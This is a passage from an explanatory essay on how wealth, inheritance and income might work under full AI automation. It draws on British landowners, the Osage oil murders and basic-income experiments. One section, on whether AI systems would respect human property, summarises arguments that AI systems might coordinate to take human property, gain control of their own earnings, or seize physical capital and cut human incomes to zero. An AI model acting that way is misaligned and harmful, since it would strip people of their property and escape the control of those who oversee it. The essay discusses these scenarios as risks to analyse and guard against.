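If the household spends the money at the end of each year, its savings follow the rule

next year's savings = 1.2 × this year's savings − $15,000

The gap between a household's savings and $75,000 therefore grows by 20 per cent a year, whether the savings are above or below that level. A household that starts with $100,000, or $25,000 above the threshold, has about $1.03 million after 20 years, or $958,000 above it. A household that starts with $60,000, or $15,000 below the threshold, runs out of money in the ninth year.

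The table shows how the threshold changes with the return. Its last column starts from $33,000, the 2025 median net worth of American families headed by someone under 35.

| Yearly return | Savings needed to spend $15,000 a year | Starting with $100,000 | Starting with $33,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $375,000 | Runs out in year 8 | Runs out in year 3 |
| 10% | $150,000 | Runs out in year 12 | Runs out in year 3 |
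| 20% | $75,000 | $1.03 million after 20 years | Runs out in year 4 |
| 40% | $37,500 | About $52 million after 20 years | Runs out in year 7 |

The median American family had a net worth of $215,900 in 2025, according to International Business Times' *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (2026). At a return of 10 per cent or more, that would be enough to live on frugally if the family could turn all of it into shares at today's prices. The claims processor, with $8,000 in the bank, would run out within a year. If she keeps saving 5 per cent of her $48,000 salary at a 4 per cent return, she will need about 18 years to reach $75,000. That is past 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation. She would reach $75,000 much sooner if returns rose well before her wage fell. A household that owned shares early in the transition could gain a great deal in those few years.

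Returns are never this steady, and a bad start can ruin a household just above the threshold. If the household with $100,000 loses more than 10 per cent in its first year, it falls below $75,000 after paying its bills, and its savings will then run out even if they earn a reliable 20 per cent every year. American households are more exposed to the stock market than they were at the height of the dot-com boom. Shares and mutual funds made up about 31 per cent of their net worth in the autumn of 2026, up from 26 per cent in 2000, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). In one week around the beginning of November, they lost about $3 trillion.

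Returns may also stay low permanently. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the economist Garett Jones's argument that capital would earn nothing if it became as abundant as air. Mowshowitz objects that human labour would then be worth nothing either, since machines could replace it in everything. Neither wages nor savings would then support anybody, although most goods might be almost free. The savings a household needs depend on prices as well as returns. If the return falls from 20 to 10 per cent while the household's cost of living falls from $15,000 to $7,500, it still needs $75,000. Cheap robots would probably lower the price of clothes and cooking more than the price of land or energy, so tenants in crowded cities would be at greater risk than in this example.

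A household safely above the threshold has most of what Widerquist wanted for people. It can turn down any employer without asking the state for money, and it can sell what it owns. It has little control beyond its own finances, since a few thousand dollars in an index fund give nobody a say in what a company builds. It also has to judge investments itself or pay for advice.

### Why the richest pull away

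Suppose someone with $10 million also earns 20 per cent a year and reinvests 90 per cent of that return. She spends $200,000 in the first year, more than thirteen times as much as the household with $100,000, and her fortune still grows by 18 per cent a year. After 20 years she has about $274 million. The household's savings have grown tenfold and are in no danger of running out, but her fortune has gone from 100 times their size to 265 times.

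The household falls behind because living expenses take up most of its return. In the first year it spends $15,000 of a $20,000 return and reinvests only a quarter. If it keeps living on $15,000 a year, it has about $750,000 after 18 years. Around then it starts to reinvest a larger share of its return than she does, and the ratio of her wealth to the household's starts to fall. Few families with $750,000 would live on so little. If the household instead always spends three quarters of its return, it has about $265,000 after 20 years, and she has more than 1,000 times as much.

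The spiral that Trammell and Patel describe therefore depends on how people save. They estimate that if everyone had the same saving rate, return and tax rate, and nobody suffered a shock to their wealth, income inequality would settle at a high level, perhaps a Gini coefficient of 0.95. Inequality would grow beyond that level if the richest people saved a larger fraction of their income, as studies find they have in the past. Piketty's explanation was that subsistence takes up a smaller share of a rich person's income, but Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, because the saving rate rises with income even among the rich. The cause matters little for their argument, since persistent savers would eventually be among the richest people whatever their motives.

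Rich investors can also get higher returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Advice that costs $5,000 a year reduces the return on $10 million by 0.05 percentage points and the return on $100,000 by 5 points. Paying that fee would raise the household's threshold from $75,000 to $100,000, which is everything it has. AI might make good advice cheap. Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with the same budget for advice will eventually get equally good advice, although larger budgets may still buy better advice.

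Access to private companies could be a more lasting advantage. Privately held firms owned 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and 19 per cent when Trammell and Patel wrote. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing value of intangible assets such as unpublished technology. Outsiders can't easily judge what such technology is worth, and publishing it would destroy some of its value, so companies raise money from a few large investors who can examine it in private. Companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public. If wealth became concentrated enough, they might not bother to go public for the little money everyone else could invest.

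Suppose access to these firms raises the rich investor's return to 25 per cent. If she still reinvests 90 per cent, her fortune grows by 22.5 per cent a year and reaches $579 million after 20 years. The household earns 20 per cent, so its wealth would grow more slowly than hers even if it spent nothing.

Small savers may get better access than this. They can already buy shares in public companies that own part of private ones, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, and AI could make it cheaper to value secret technology or to pool small sums. Governments could let banks invest deposits more freely, or make it easier for young companies to go public. Trammell and Patel think all this could narrow the gap but doubt it would close it. They also mention that most of the gains from railways went to people who moved goods by rail, and comparatively little to the railways' owners. This weakens their case,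 because if AI follows that pattern, a fund that owns a bit of every public company could do nearly as well as a stake in an AI developer.

Differences in attitudes to risk would make wealth even more unequal. The Kelly rule describes how much an investor should stake to make her wealth grow fastest in the long run. For example, a repeated bet might double the stake with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise lose it. An investor who follows the rule stakes 20 per cent of her wealth each time and gains about 2 per cent a round in the long run. If she stakes only 5 per cent, she gains less than 1 per cent a round, and if she stakes half, she loses about 3 per cent a round, even though every bet is in her favour. Trammell and Patel point out that when saving rates and opportunities are equal, people who invest in roughly this way end up owning nearly everything.

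"Capital in the 22nd Century" advises anyone who wants a significant share of the future's wealth but isn't yet rich to take unusually large risks. It says that most who try this will go bust, but that nothing else offers a chance of catching up. For a household near the threshold, this is terrible advice unless the household cares more about its rank than about having enough to eat. With $100,000, it probably can't both stay secure and keep up with the richest.

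### Inheritance and ambition

Today most people save part of their wages, live on those savings in old age, and leave behind an economy with more capital, which raises the next generation's wages. Under full automation, more capital would no longer raise wages, because it could produce without young workers' labor. A child's wealth would depend on how much wealth her parents had per child and what fraction of it they passed on. Her parents' knowledge and connections, which now help children earn, would matter much less.

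Family fortunes have often ended when an heir spent the money, but the descendants could start again by working. In an automated economy, neither the heir nor the children could earn the money back, so Trammell and Patel expect families to rely more on trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. They also suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people at the bottom may spend their savings. Either arrangement would protect an income for life but reduce control, since the heir could not sell the asset or use it to start something of her own.

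Charitable foundations could grow too. American law requires them to spend 5 per cent of their assets each year, but with a return of 20 per cent their assets could still grow by about 15 per cent a year.

The writer Rudolf Laine has a different reason for expecting existing fortunes to count for more. Laine argues that talent is currently hard to buy, because gifted people are rare and hard for outsiders to recognise, and many of them care more about their own projects than about a salary. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, and Blue Origin had far more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has been far more successful. An AI system as good as the best engineer would be much easier to hire, because anyone who could afford the computing could run as many copies as they liked. An investor who now has to find and persuade a founder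 could instead pay for hundreds of AI-run start-ups.

Laine concludes that people without capital would lose their main ways of improving their social position. Founders and scientists would compete with machines that the rich could rent in any quantity. Politics might stay open to them for longer, since voters may insist on human representatives and politicians make the rules. In Laine's best case, society resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone is comfortable but hardly anyone's position changes, and a family's importance depends on whether its grandparents held the right assets at the right time.

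Trammell and Patel describe a similar loss. New fortunes now go partly to founders and early employees, so the largest investors of the past don't capture everything. If AI systems become the entrepreneurs, their owners also get that share. Laine's argument is weaker for the years before full automation, when cheap AI tools let a small team do work that used to need a large company. Laine accepts this and sees the present as perhaps the last great opportunity for ambitious people. If so, it is open mainly to people with enough money to recover from a failed venture.

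### Whether it matters that others have more

Mowshowitz agrees that inequality would grow without limit under the essay's assumptions, but doesn't consider this bad in itself. Mowshowitz would happily let other people own galaxies, given a thousand times today's wealth and an end to ageing and death. *Dos Capital* also cites a review of studies in *Nature* which found that economic inequality does not by itself lead to poor well-being or mental health.

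In Stratechery, Ben Thompson asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if they could satisfy every material desire. He also thinks happiness depends on how people compare themselves with others. As a child in small-town Wisconsin, he took his first flight at about ten and felt privileged because many of his friends had never flown. Now everyone can see other people's private jets on social media. On this view, people might live better than any billionaire does today and still resent the owners of galaxies. Thompson considers that a sad fact about human nature, but not a justification for controls on capital.

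Thompson's first point assumes that someone will pay the robots' owners to serve people who have nothing to offer. The investor Garry Tan is similarly optimistic, and Mowshowitz replies that prices would fall and quality would rise, but anyone without enough capital would still starve. Thompson's point is stronger for a household that does have enough capital. It can eat and refuse a bad employer whether its neighbour has a million dollars or a trillion. Its relative wealth matters when both want the same scarce thing, such as seaside land or a legislator's attention. Mowshowitz accepts that people are often right to fear inequality because it leads to power. He and Thompson also doubt that today's property law would survive such an upheaval, and if it didn't, even the richest owners might lose their wealth.

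### People who start with little

People below the threshold would have to live on something other than savings. Mowshowitz thinks they would depend on redistribution or private charity to survive, and expects the cost to be tiny relative to the economy's wealth. He adds that government redistribution is also a form of charity once these people have no leverage. Trammell and Patel would have governments tax capital, especially large inheritances, and use some of the money to top up small ones.

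Young people would mostly be in this position. Families headed by someone aged 75 or over had a median net worth of $504,000 in 2025, about 15 times the figure for families headed by someone under 35, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.* Households headed by someone under 40 held less than 7 per cent of all household wealth in late 2025, according to Wealth in America, a site that compiles Federal Reserve data. Part of this gap is normal, because older people have had decades to save from their pay. If wages disappeared, today's young people would lose the usual way of closing it and would have to wait for their parents to give them money or die, a wait that would grow if people lived longer.

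Many people already depend on their families. In 2025, 49 per cent of American adults under 30 lived with a parent, 12 percentage points more than in 2019, according to the Federal Reserve. A parent who controls a grown child's only source of income has a good deal of power over where the child lives and whom she marries. Even a kind parent has this power, as Pettit's example of the servant shows.

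Existing wealth gaps between racial groups could also become permanent. DeSilver reports in *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (2026) that the median white household had $332,100 in 2025, the median Hispanic household $79,600, and the median Black household $36,800, a quarter less than in 2022. At a 20 per cent return and $15,000 of spending a year, the white household is far above the threshold, the Hispanic household is barely above it, and the Black household runs out of money in the fourth year. These figures include homes, so they overstate what each household could invest.

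Poor countries would face much the same problem. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers far more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that this source of growth ends if machines can run without workers, and that countries' relative incomes then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with. A country with a twentieth of America's capital per person would continue to have about a twentieth of America's income per person, or less if its people had to spend most of their returns on food.

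Some countries have oil or minerals that an automated economy would need, and American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf for its energy. But payments for natural resources make up only about 5 per cent of world income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of those resources, their share of world income would not rise much above that for a long time. These countries often don't own the resources in their own territory, and foreigners hold about half of South Africa's.

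## When a new economy overtakes property owners: British landowners and the Osage

A household with enough shares to live on still needs courts, police and company managers to respect its ownership. Nobody knows whether they would keep doing so for people who no longer contribute much to production, but two groups have lived through something similar. British landowners saw factories and railways overtake farming while they still had great influence in Parliament. The Osage, a Native American nation in Oklahoma, owned a rich oilfield in the 1920s but had little influence over the courts and officials around them. Both groups had good legal title, but most of the landowners' heirs stayed rich, whereas guardians and swindlers robbed many Osage owners, and neighbours murdered some of them for their shares.

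### British landowners from the 1870s to the 1940s

From the 1870s, imported grain pushed down the price of British crops, and farm rents fell in turn. The average rent per acre fell by 29 per cent between 1877 and 1901 and, after a partial recovery, by another 26 per cent between 1921 and 1936. At Holkham in Norfolk, rents fell by 45 per cent in about 20 years, and the estate still had trouble finding tenants. When a new manager arrived at the Duke of Wellington's estate in 1892, every farm tenant was getting a 30 per cent discount on rent.

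Many families could not easily move their money out of land because their ancestors had put the estate in a "strict settlement". This kind of family trust gave the head of the family the income from the estate for life but reserved the land itself for the next heir. Landowners needed a way out of farming, and they had enough votes in Parliament to change the law. The Settled Land Acts of 1882 and 1890 let the head of the family sell the land, and even the country house, and choose how to invest the proceeds, which still belonged to the settlement.

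They were less successful at keeping taxes down. Estate duty, introduced in 1894, at first took up to 8 per cent of a rich person's estate. The top rate reached 40 per cent in 1920, 65 per cent in 1941 and 80 per cent by 1950. If a fortune did not grow and was taxed in full, two deaths at 40 per cent would leave 36 per cent of it, and two at 80 per cent would leave 4 per cent.

Land sales peaked around the First World War. Mark Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* gives the generally accepted figure of about 6 million acres sold between 1910 and 1921, mostly to the farmers who already rented the land. *England Changing Hands* cites a more dramatic 1921 claim that a quarter of England and Wales had changed hands in four years. The historians John Beckett and Michael Turner have since questioned the scale of these sales.

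One of the sellers was George Strode of Devon, whose family had owned just under 2,800 acres in 1873. In the summer of 1919 he auctioned land with reserve prices totalling £43,095. The following January he asked his broker to put £22,000 of the family's money into eleven securities. Of this, £15,000 went into Australian state bonds, and the rest went into investments that included shares in Melbourne's electricity supply and in railways in Argentina and Canada. Strode told the broker he did not want to speculate. The Australian bonds paid an average of 4.3 per cent a year. Rothery values the Strode estate at 35 times its annual rent, and land at that price yielded less than 3 per cent.

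### What the heirs kept

Rothery looked up the wills of 250 landowners from Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire who died between 1870 and 1935. They left an average of about £78,000 each, and the amounts held up through the worst years for farming. But until 1926 the official valuations left out property still in a family settlement, so a family that sold its land and took the money out of the settlement would have looked richer in the valuations even if its wealth hadn't changed.

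Hereditary peers, the dukes, earls and barons who sat in the House of Lords, were wealthier still. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, their mean wealth at death fell from over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century to about £5 million after the Second World War. It then rose to nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. These figures exclude family trusts, so the true ones are probably higher. Even at the low point, the average peer was among the richest 1 per cent in Britain.

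Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, yet peers' recorded fortunes grew. This suggests that they already owned a good deal besides farmland, although the records leave out settled estates, where the fall in land prices would have been clearest. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) dates the serious decline in peers' fortunes from the Second World War. It also finds an earlier fall among the old landed peers, which the average hides because businessmen with new titles were much richer between the wars. The gap between the two groups later disappeared, so the postwar decline probably had a cause that affected rich people in general. The richest 1 per cent owned about 70 per cent of Britain's wealth around 1900 and less than 20 per cent in the early 1980s.

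Taxation is the most likely cause. Peers who inherited their titles just after the top rate of estate duty doubled in 1920 left nearly £10 million less when they died, in 2018 prices, than those who inherited just before. Some of that money had gone into trusts or to children during the owner's lifetime, so the families lost less than that.

Wealth also lasts for a long time in families without titles. Clark and Cummins used rare surnames to follow English families from 1858 to 2012 and estimated that the elasticity of wealth between generations was 0.70 to 0.75. On that estimate, the children of a family with 100 times the typical wealth can expect to have about 25 to 32 times the typical wealth (100^0.70 to 100^0.75). After five generations, the family's descendants can expect to have two to three times the typical wealth.

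The landowners lost far more power than money. All 26 ducal estates shrank between 1877 and 1966, though only four disappeared. The House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation in 1911. An heir who lived on Australian bonds could still refuse any job, but he no longer had hundreds of tenants depending on him and had no influence over how Australia spent his money.

### The argument that owners cannot keep up with a new economy

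Some writers on AI see the decline of the British aristocracy as a warning. Landowners held most of Britain's capital and controlled its politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but within 200 years they were minor figures. People might likewise own everything when advanced AI arrives and still lose control of the economy, even if nobody breaks the law.

One reason property owners fall behind is that the most valuable kind of capital changes. Owning farmland gave nobody a claim on a cotton mill, and people who own houses or banks today may likewise have no claim on whatever an AI economy needs most. To protect themselves by diversifying, owners would need shares in the few new firms that produce most of the growth in an industrial revolution. Many of those firms grow from a small loan and their own profits and never sell shares to outsiders.

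Owners also find it hard to charge the full value of what they supply. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that left the farmer with little more than a living. He did not know what a mill on the same field could earn. If farmers would pay £20 a year for the field and a mill owner could make £500 from it, competition between landlords would keep the rent much closer to £20. The mill owner would keep the rest and could buy capital with it. AI systems that trade on their own account could build up wealth in the same way, and the human shareholders of an AI-run company might understand its business too poorly to stop them.

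Small losses of ownership add up. Suppose people own all capital at first and 2 per cent of their share passes to AI systems in each round of growth. If none of it returned, people would own about half after 35 rounds and less than 2 per cent after 200. If taxes or land rents returned 1 per cent of the AI systems' share to people in each round, the human share would settle at one third, because 2 per cent of one third equals 1 per cent of two thirds.

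The British figures confirm the common reply that the landowners' heirs did well, but Britain is a favourable example. The French monarchy, the Ottoman sultans and the Qing dynasty also had great wealth before their countries industrialised, and they lost most of it to revolution or defeat.

Another reply is that industrialists and workers grew rich because they worked for themselves, whereas an AI system might work entirely for its owner. Landowners with 40 per cent of the capital would have had little trouble keeping up if they had also commanded 40 per cent of the engineers and managers, all working to enrich them. Even AI systems with goals of their own might save little, since competition between them would push their pay down towards the cost of running them. This reply is strong as long as the systems are loyal, but nobody can take that for granted.

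The British evidence only partly supports the warning. Peers and squires bought into the new economy, often through dull investments such as government bonds. Their largest recorded losses came later, when governments that answered to a mass electorate taxed the rich to pay for wars and public services. But the records begin in 1858, about a century after industrialisation started, so they can't show how far landowners had already fallen behind the first industrialists.

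### The Osage and their oil

After settlers and the federal government pushed them out of Kansas, the Osage used the proceeds from their land there to buy the land that made them rich, about 1.5 million acres in what is now Osage County, Oklahoma. Congress later insisted on dividing the reservation into private plots, but Osage leaders persuaded it to leave everything under the ground in common ownership. Under the Osage Allotment Act of 1906, each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received about 650 acres of surface land and an equal share of the income from oil, gas and other minerals. These shares became known as headrights. The federal government held the minerals in trust, collected the oil companies' payments and passed them on. Owners could not freely sell their headrights, but heirs could inherit them.

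By the mid-1920s a headright paid about $13,000 a year, while the average American worker earned about $1,500. Some people had inherited several headrights from relatives. Oil companies did the drilling, so the Osage received income from an industry that did not need their work. Their position was close to that of someone who lives on shares in a fully automated economy.

The law, however, allowed officials to treat Osage adults as incompetent to manage their own money. Officials judged competency largely by ancestry, so anyone they classed as a "full-blood" was likely to be given a guardian, however well she handled her affairs. County courts appointed the guardians, who were usually local white lawyers, bankers or businessmen. From 1921, an adult without a certificate of competency could receive no more than $1,000 of her own income each quarter. When headright payments peaked, that was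 less than a third of the income from one headright, and other people controlled the rest.

Guardians charged fees, lent their wards' money to friends, and sold them goods from their own shops at inflated prices. One government study estimated that guardians had taken at least $8 million by 1925. Victims could complain to the county court, but its judge had often appointed the guardian.

The inheritance rules gave some people a motive for murder. Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman, had married a white man whose uncle, William Hale, was a powerful local cattleman. Between 1921 and 1923, an accomplice of Hale's shot one of her sisters, a bomb killed another sister and that sister's husband, and her mother died of suspected poisoning. The family's headrights were passing to Mollie, and her husband stood to inherit them if she died too. Local investigators failed to solve the killings. Federal agents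 then built a case, Mollie's husband pleaded guilty in 1926, and in 1929 a jury convicted Hale of murdering another Osage. The official count for these years is about 24 murders, but the journalist David Grann, who searched the records for other suspicious deaths, argues that there were many more.

In 1925 Congress barred people without Indian ancestry from inheriting the headrights of Osage people who had at least half Indian ancestry. It also barred anyone convicted of killing an Osage from inheriting from the victim. A white husband could no longer gain a headright by killing a wife covered by the new ancestry rule. But the law did not return the headrights that others had already taken, and people and institutions outside the Osage Nation still own about a quarter of all headrights.

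### Which protections failed and which lasted

The Osage have kept common ownership of the minerals. An individual owner who was in debt or under pressure from a swindler could not sell the oilfield, whereas people with certificates of competency could sell much of their surface land, and most of it passed to outsiders. The 1906 law protected the minerals for only 25 years, but Congress kept extending the protection and made it indefinite in 1978. Owning the minerals still gives the Osage some power over what others do in the county. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled that a wind-farm developer had needed a mineral lease because it had dug up and crushed rock for its turbines' foundations.

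The federal trust was much less reliable as a manager. In 1999 the Osage sued the government for mishandling their royalties and trust funds, and in 2011 the government agreed to pay them $380 million. That was about $170,000 per headright before legal fees, but by then almost everyone who had owned a headright during the oil boom was dead.

In 1925, a headright gave its owner plenty of income without work, and she could not lose it through a bad sale. But officials could declare her incompetent, which took away her control of the money and made her easier to rob. British landowners faced nothing similar. When Henry Chaplin, a Lincolnshire landowner famous for gambling, had to sell his estates in 1897, he was a member of the Cabinet, and no court appointed a guardian to manage his affairs.

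The Osage guardianships matter for AI because a test of competence can change. If AI systems invested far better than any human, a government could argue that everyone needed a guardian for their own good. An honest guardian might even raise people's incomes, but they would depend on whoever appointed the guardian and would need courts willing to hear their complaints.

We can't predict what AI will do from either history. Industrialists were human beings who bought country houses, accepted titles and sent their children to school with the landowners' children, so the two groups had many reasons to protect each other's property. The change also took generations. The Osage were about two thousand people in a state of two million, and racism made it easier for their neighbours to excuse the theft. Humanity, by contrast, would begin with control of every government and army. But the Osage could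 eventually appeal to a federal government stronger than their persecutors. People might have nobody to appeal to if AI systems, or a small group that controlled them, became the strongest power.

### Whether AI systems would respect human property

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the law could still protect people in that position. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell, so she cares less about whether the locals share her values than about whether they obey the law and respect her property. If robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, they have a reason not to undermine it by robbing humans.

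Guive Assadi also argues in *The case for AI property rights* that property rights come more from the logic of coordination than from innate human values. Anthropologists describe hunter-gatherers who virtually oblige a hunter to hand over what he kills, so respect for private property is hardly built into human nature. Owners respect each other's claims because each is safer when everyone does. To show what can happen when people don't defend each other's rights, Assadi gives the example of Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. Niemöller had expected only other people to lose their rights, but he turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation.

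Matthew Barnett, who expects wages to eventually fall below subsistence, adds that the law should give AI systems something to lose. AI systems that can own property and make contracts can pursue their goals by trading, while those the law treats purely as tools may have to overthrow the legal system to get anything they want. Barnett expects humans' share of wealth and influence to shrink even if the transition is peaceful, but thinks individuals could still live better than they do now, just as many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did.

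Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to make a similar case. They argue that current law puts people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. A side that attacks alone gets 4 and its victim gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is then always the better choice. Now suppose that AI systems can make contracts and hold property, and that trade raises the value of peace to 6. Neither side then gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Each might still attack out of fear, but with these numbers peace is the better choice for a side that believes the other is more than one-third likely to stay peaceful.

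This solution depends on both sides gaining a lot from trade. In Restrepo's model, people's work is eventually worth only the small amount of computing it saves. Peace might then be worth 3.001 to the AI systems instead of 6, and attacking would again leave them better off. Hanson's argument avoids this weakness because it relies on what AI systems gain from keeping the law among themselves.

Mowshowitz doubts that they would need to include people. AI systems could coordinate to take human property while respecting one another's, as dominant groups have often done to rich but powerless minorities. The Osage case supports this objection. White Oklahomans stole from Osage families for years without making their own farms and bank accounts less secure, because everyone knew whom the guardianship rules applied to. The line between people and AI systems would be at least as clear. Such lines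 can move, as Niemöller's experience shows, but AI systems that understood each other well might trust this one not to.

Mowshowitz also sees a problem with giving AI systems property. They would find it hard to do business without it, but if they had it, they would probably get the best returns and end up with nearly all the capital, even if they never broke a law. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a superintelligence would not care about human title deeds at all.

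*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, by a writer whom Hanson partly persuaded, considers when a powerful AI system would take a person's property. At first glance, it would do so if the property was worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever the person would have produced with it. As people's work loses value, theft becomes more tempting, so protection depends mostly on the cost of taking the property. That cost could be high if a theft alarmed other AI owners or disrupted their contracts.

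The threat could also come from the people who control the AI systems. Mowshowitz expects that a small group controlling superintelligent AI would probably share some of the wealth but keep the power to decide how much. Everyone else's property would then be secure only while that group wanted it to be. In Osage County, too, the danger came from neighbours who controlled the courts.

### A shrinking share of a growing economy

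Growiec and colleagues describe what could happen if AI systems own property and leave people's property alone. Companies might let AI systems control their own earnings because this helped the companies compete, or the systems might take that control themselves. The systems could own property as legal persons or through human front men. People and AI systems would then both accumulate capital in a "dual" economy, and the human-owned share of capital would approach zero.

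People could still become richer in such an economy. Suppose they start with 99 per cent of all capital, AI systems have the other 1 per cent, and both earn 20 per cent a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, while people spend three quarters of their return, so people's capital grows by 5 per cent a year. After 50 years people have more than 11 times as much capital as they started with, but their share of all capital has fallen to about 11 per cent.

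Growiec and colleagues are less optimistic about this scenario. They expect AI systems to capture all the benefits of faster growth while the human economy stays relatively stagnant. Inequality between people might be fairly limited, because few of them would own much of the booming part of the economy. When modeling inequality within a country, they treat capital owned by AI systems the same as capital owned by foreigners, since in both cases the income goes to someone outside the population.

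Owning only a small share of the world's capital might make people safer in one respect. The Osage attracted thieves partly because they were so much richer than their neighbours, and people who owned a thousandth of the world's capital might not be worth robbing. But that thousandth could include much of the habitable land, and water and mineral rights that AI systems wanted for power stations and data centres. Growiec and colleagues warn that two economies on one planet could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals. Sufficiently capable AI systems might then take all physical capital and set human incomes at any level they liked, possibly zero.

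If property rights held, the AI systems might outbid people for these resources. A landowner could profit greatly from that, as the Earl of Carnarvon did from the coal under his Nottinghamshire estate. A tenant would need an income that rose with rents and food prices.

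## Cash without conditions: experiments in the United States and Kenya

People who own no land or shares would need an income from someone else, and the simplest to arrange is a regular cash payment with no conditions. Widerquist thinks such a payment would be enough to make people free if it covered their basic needs. No country has a permanent universal basic income, as Growiec and colleagues note, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that pay a limited number of people for a few years. These experiments are a fairly good guide to what people do with extra cash while they can still earn a wage, but not to who would fund the payments once wages had shrunk, which is mostly a question about taxing capital.

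### The OpenResearch study

From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities working with the nonprofit OpenResearch in Texas and Illinois paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly chosen participants and $50 a month to the other 2,000. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backs OpenResearch, according to The Hill. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) measured how the larger payments affected people's work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, and revised their estimates in September 2025 and January 2026.

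The participants were between 21 and 40 years old, and their household incomes were at most three times the federal poverty line. Those incomes averaged about $29,900 a year, so $1,000 a month raised the average by 40 per cent. When the study began, 58 per cent had a job, 57 per cent had children at home and about 20 per cent had a bachelor's degree. Most had answered a letter about a programme paying "$50 or more" a month, so they had no reason to expect $1,000. The charities left out people on disability benefits or in subsidised housing because they might have lost more in benefits than they gained. Illinois passed a law so that recipients would not lose their food aid or health insurance because of the payments.

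People who got $1,000 a month had an employment rate 4.1 percentage points lower than the comparison group. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less and earned about $1,800 a year less, or roughly 5 per cent. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Their households received $11,400 a year more in cash than those in the comparison group and earned about $3,200 less, so their total income was still about $8,200 higher.

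The first version of the paper, in July 2024, estimated that employment fell by only 2 points. The current figure combines surveys with employers' reports to state unemployment insurance agencies. The reports alone show a fall of 6.6 points. The effect grew over time and then seemed to shrink towards the end, when recipients did more to look for work. After the payments stopped, the remaining gap in employment was no longer statistically significant. *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, by Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, sets out a plan for analysing the period up to March 2026. That analysis should show whether time away from work did any lasting harm.

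Recipients also kept time diaries on a phone app. They spent most of the hours they gained on leisure, and some on travel other than commuting. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients also recorded whom they were with, and the only change that stood out was less time "with my boss". Even that could be chance, given how many categories the researchers tested.

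Recipients saved little of the money on balance. A companion paper on household finances by Alexander Bartik, Elizabeth Rhodes and others found that they spent at least $300 a month more than the comparison group, with the largest increases in spending on housing, food and cars. They were also more likely to move house or change neighbourhood. Some moved to a different labour market, but job prospects there were not measurably better.

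### Choice and well-being

The payments gave people more choice about how to live, but made them feel better only temporarily. Stress, mental distress and food insecurity all fell during the first year, but these gains had faded by the second and third years, according to an OpenResearch report that Futurism quotes. Life satisfaction also improved at first and then fell back. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Sarah Miller and colleagues, 2025) found no improvement in physical health, although recipients used more medical care. Recipients were also 4.2 points more likely to report a disability, perhaps because they saw doctors more often, or because some who had stopped working found it easier to explain this to themselves as a health problem.

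The money still seemed to be helping recipients in the third year. They were still spending more and working less, which they presumably preferred to the alternative. People can get used to having more options and no longer report feeling better for it, much as they get used to a pay rise. Recipients also knew that the payments would soon end. Vivalt and colleagues see the main benefit as greater choice and higher consumption, even if few people use the money for any one purpose.

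Recipients were more willing to take financial risks, more likely to have an idea for a business and more likely to expect to start one within five years. But they were not significantly more likely to have started one, and the businesses they did start were small. One participant, for example, bought a vending machine for an apartment block. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues cannot rule out an increase of up to 2.6 percentage points in the share starting a business. The effect seemed to grow over time, so three years may have been too short to detect it. People in their twenties also seemed to get slightly more education, but the difference could easily be chance.

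The results on jobs matter most for whether $1,000 a month lets people turn down bad offers. If it does, one would expect recipients to wait longer and end up with better jobs. They did wait longer. An average spell without work lasted 7.8 months in the comparison group and 0.8 months more among recipients. The Decoder reports that recipients were also more selective, preferring interesting or meaningful work, but this finding is weak because it disappears once Vivalt and colleagues correct for the number of questions they asked. They found no improvement in job quality using 35 measures, including pay, benefits, schedules, discrimination and stress. The January 2026 figures rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour.

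This result is disappointing for Pettit and Lovett, who expect a basic income to protect workers by letting them quit. But the study tested their idea only partly. Most people can't live on $12,000 a year, so recipients could delay taking a job but usually still needed one. They were also scattered among millions of other workers in 19 counties, so employers had no reason to treat people better just because one applicant in several thousand could afford to turn down a job. If every applicant could afford to, employers might have to offer more.

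### A lump sum, two years or twelve years in Kenya

An experiment in rural Kenya comes closer to a universal payment, because the charity GiveDirectly paid every adult in the villages it chose. Abhijit Banerjee, Michael Faye and colleagues (2023) report the early results in *Universal Basic Income*. The experiment covered 295 villages, which the researchers assigned to four groups at random:

| Group | Villages | What each adult received |
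|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 44 | About $0.75 a day for 12 years |
| Short-term | 80 | About $0.75 a day for 2 years |
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500 at the start |
| Comparison | 100 | Nothing |

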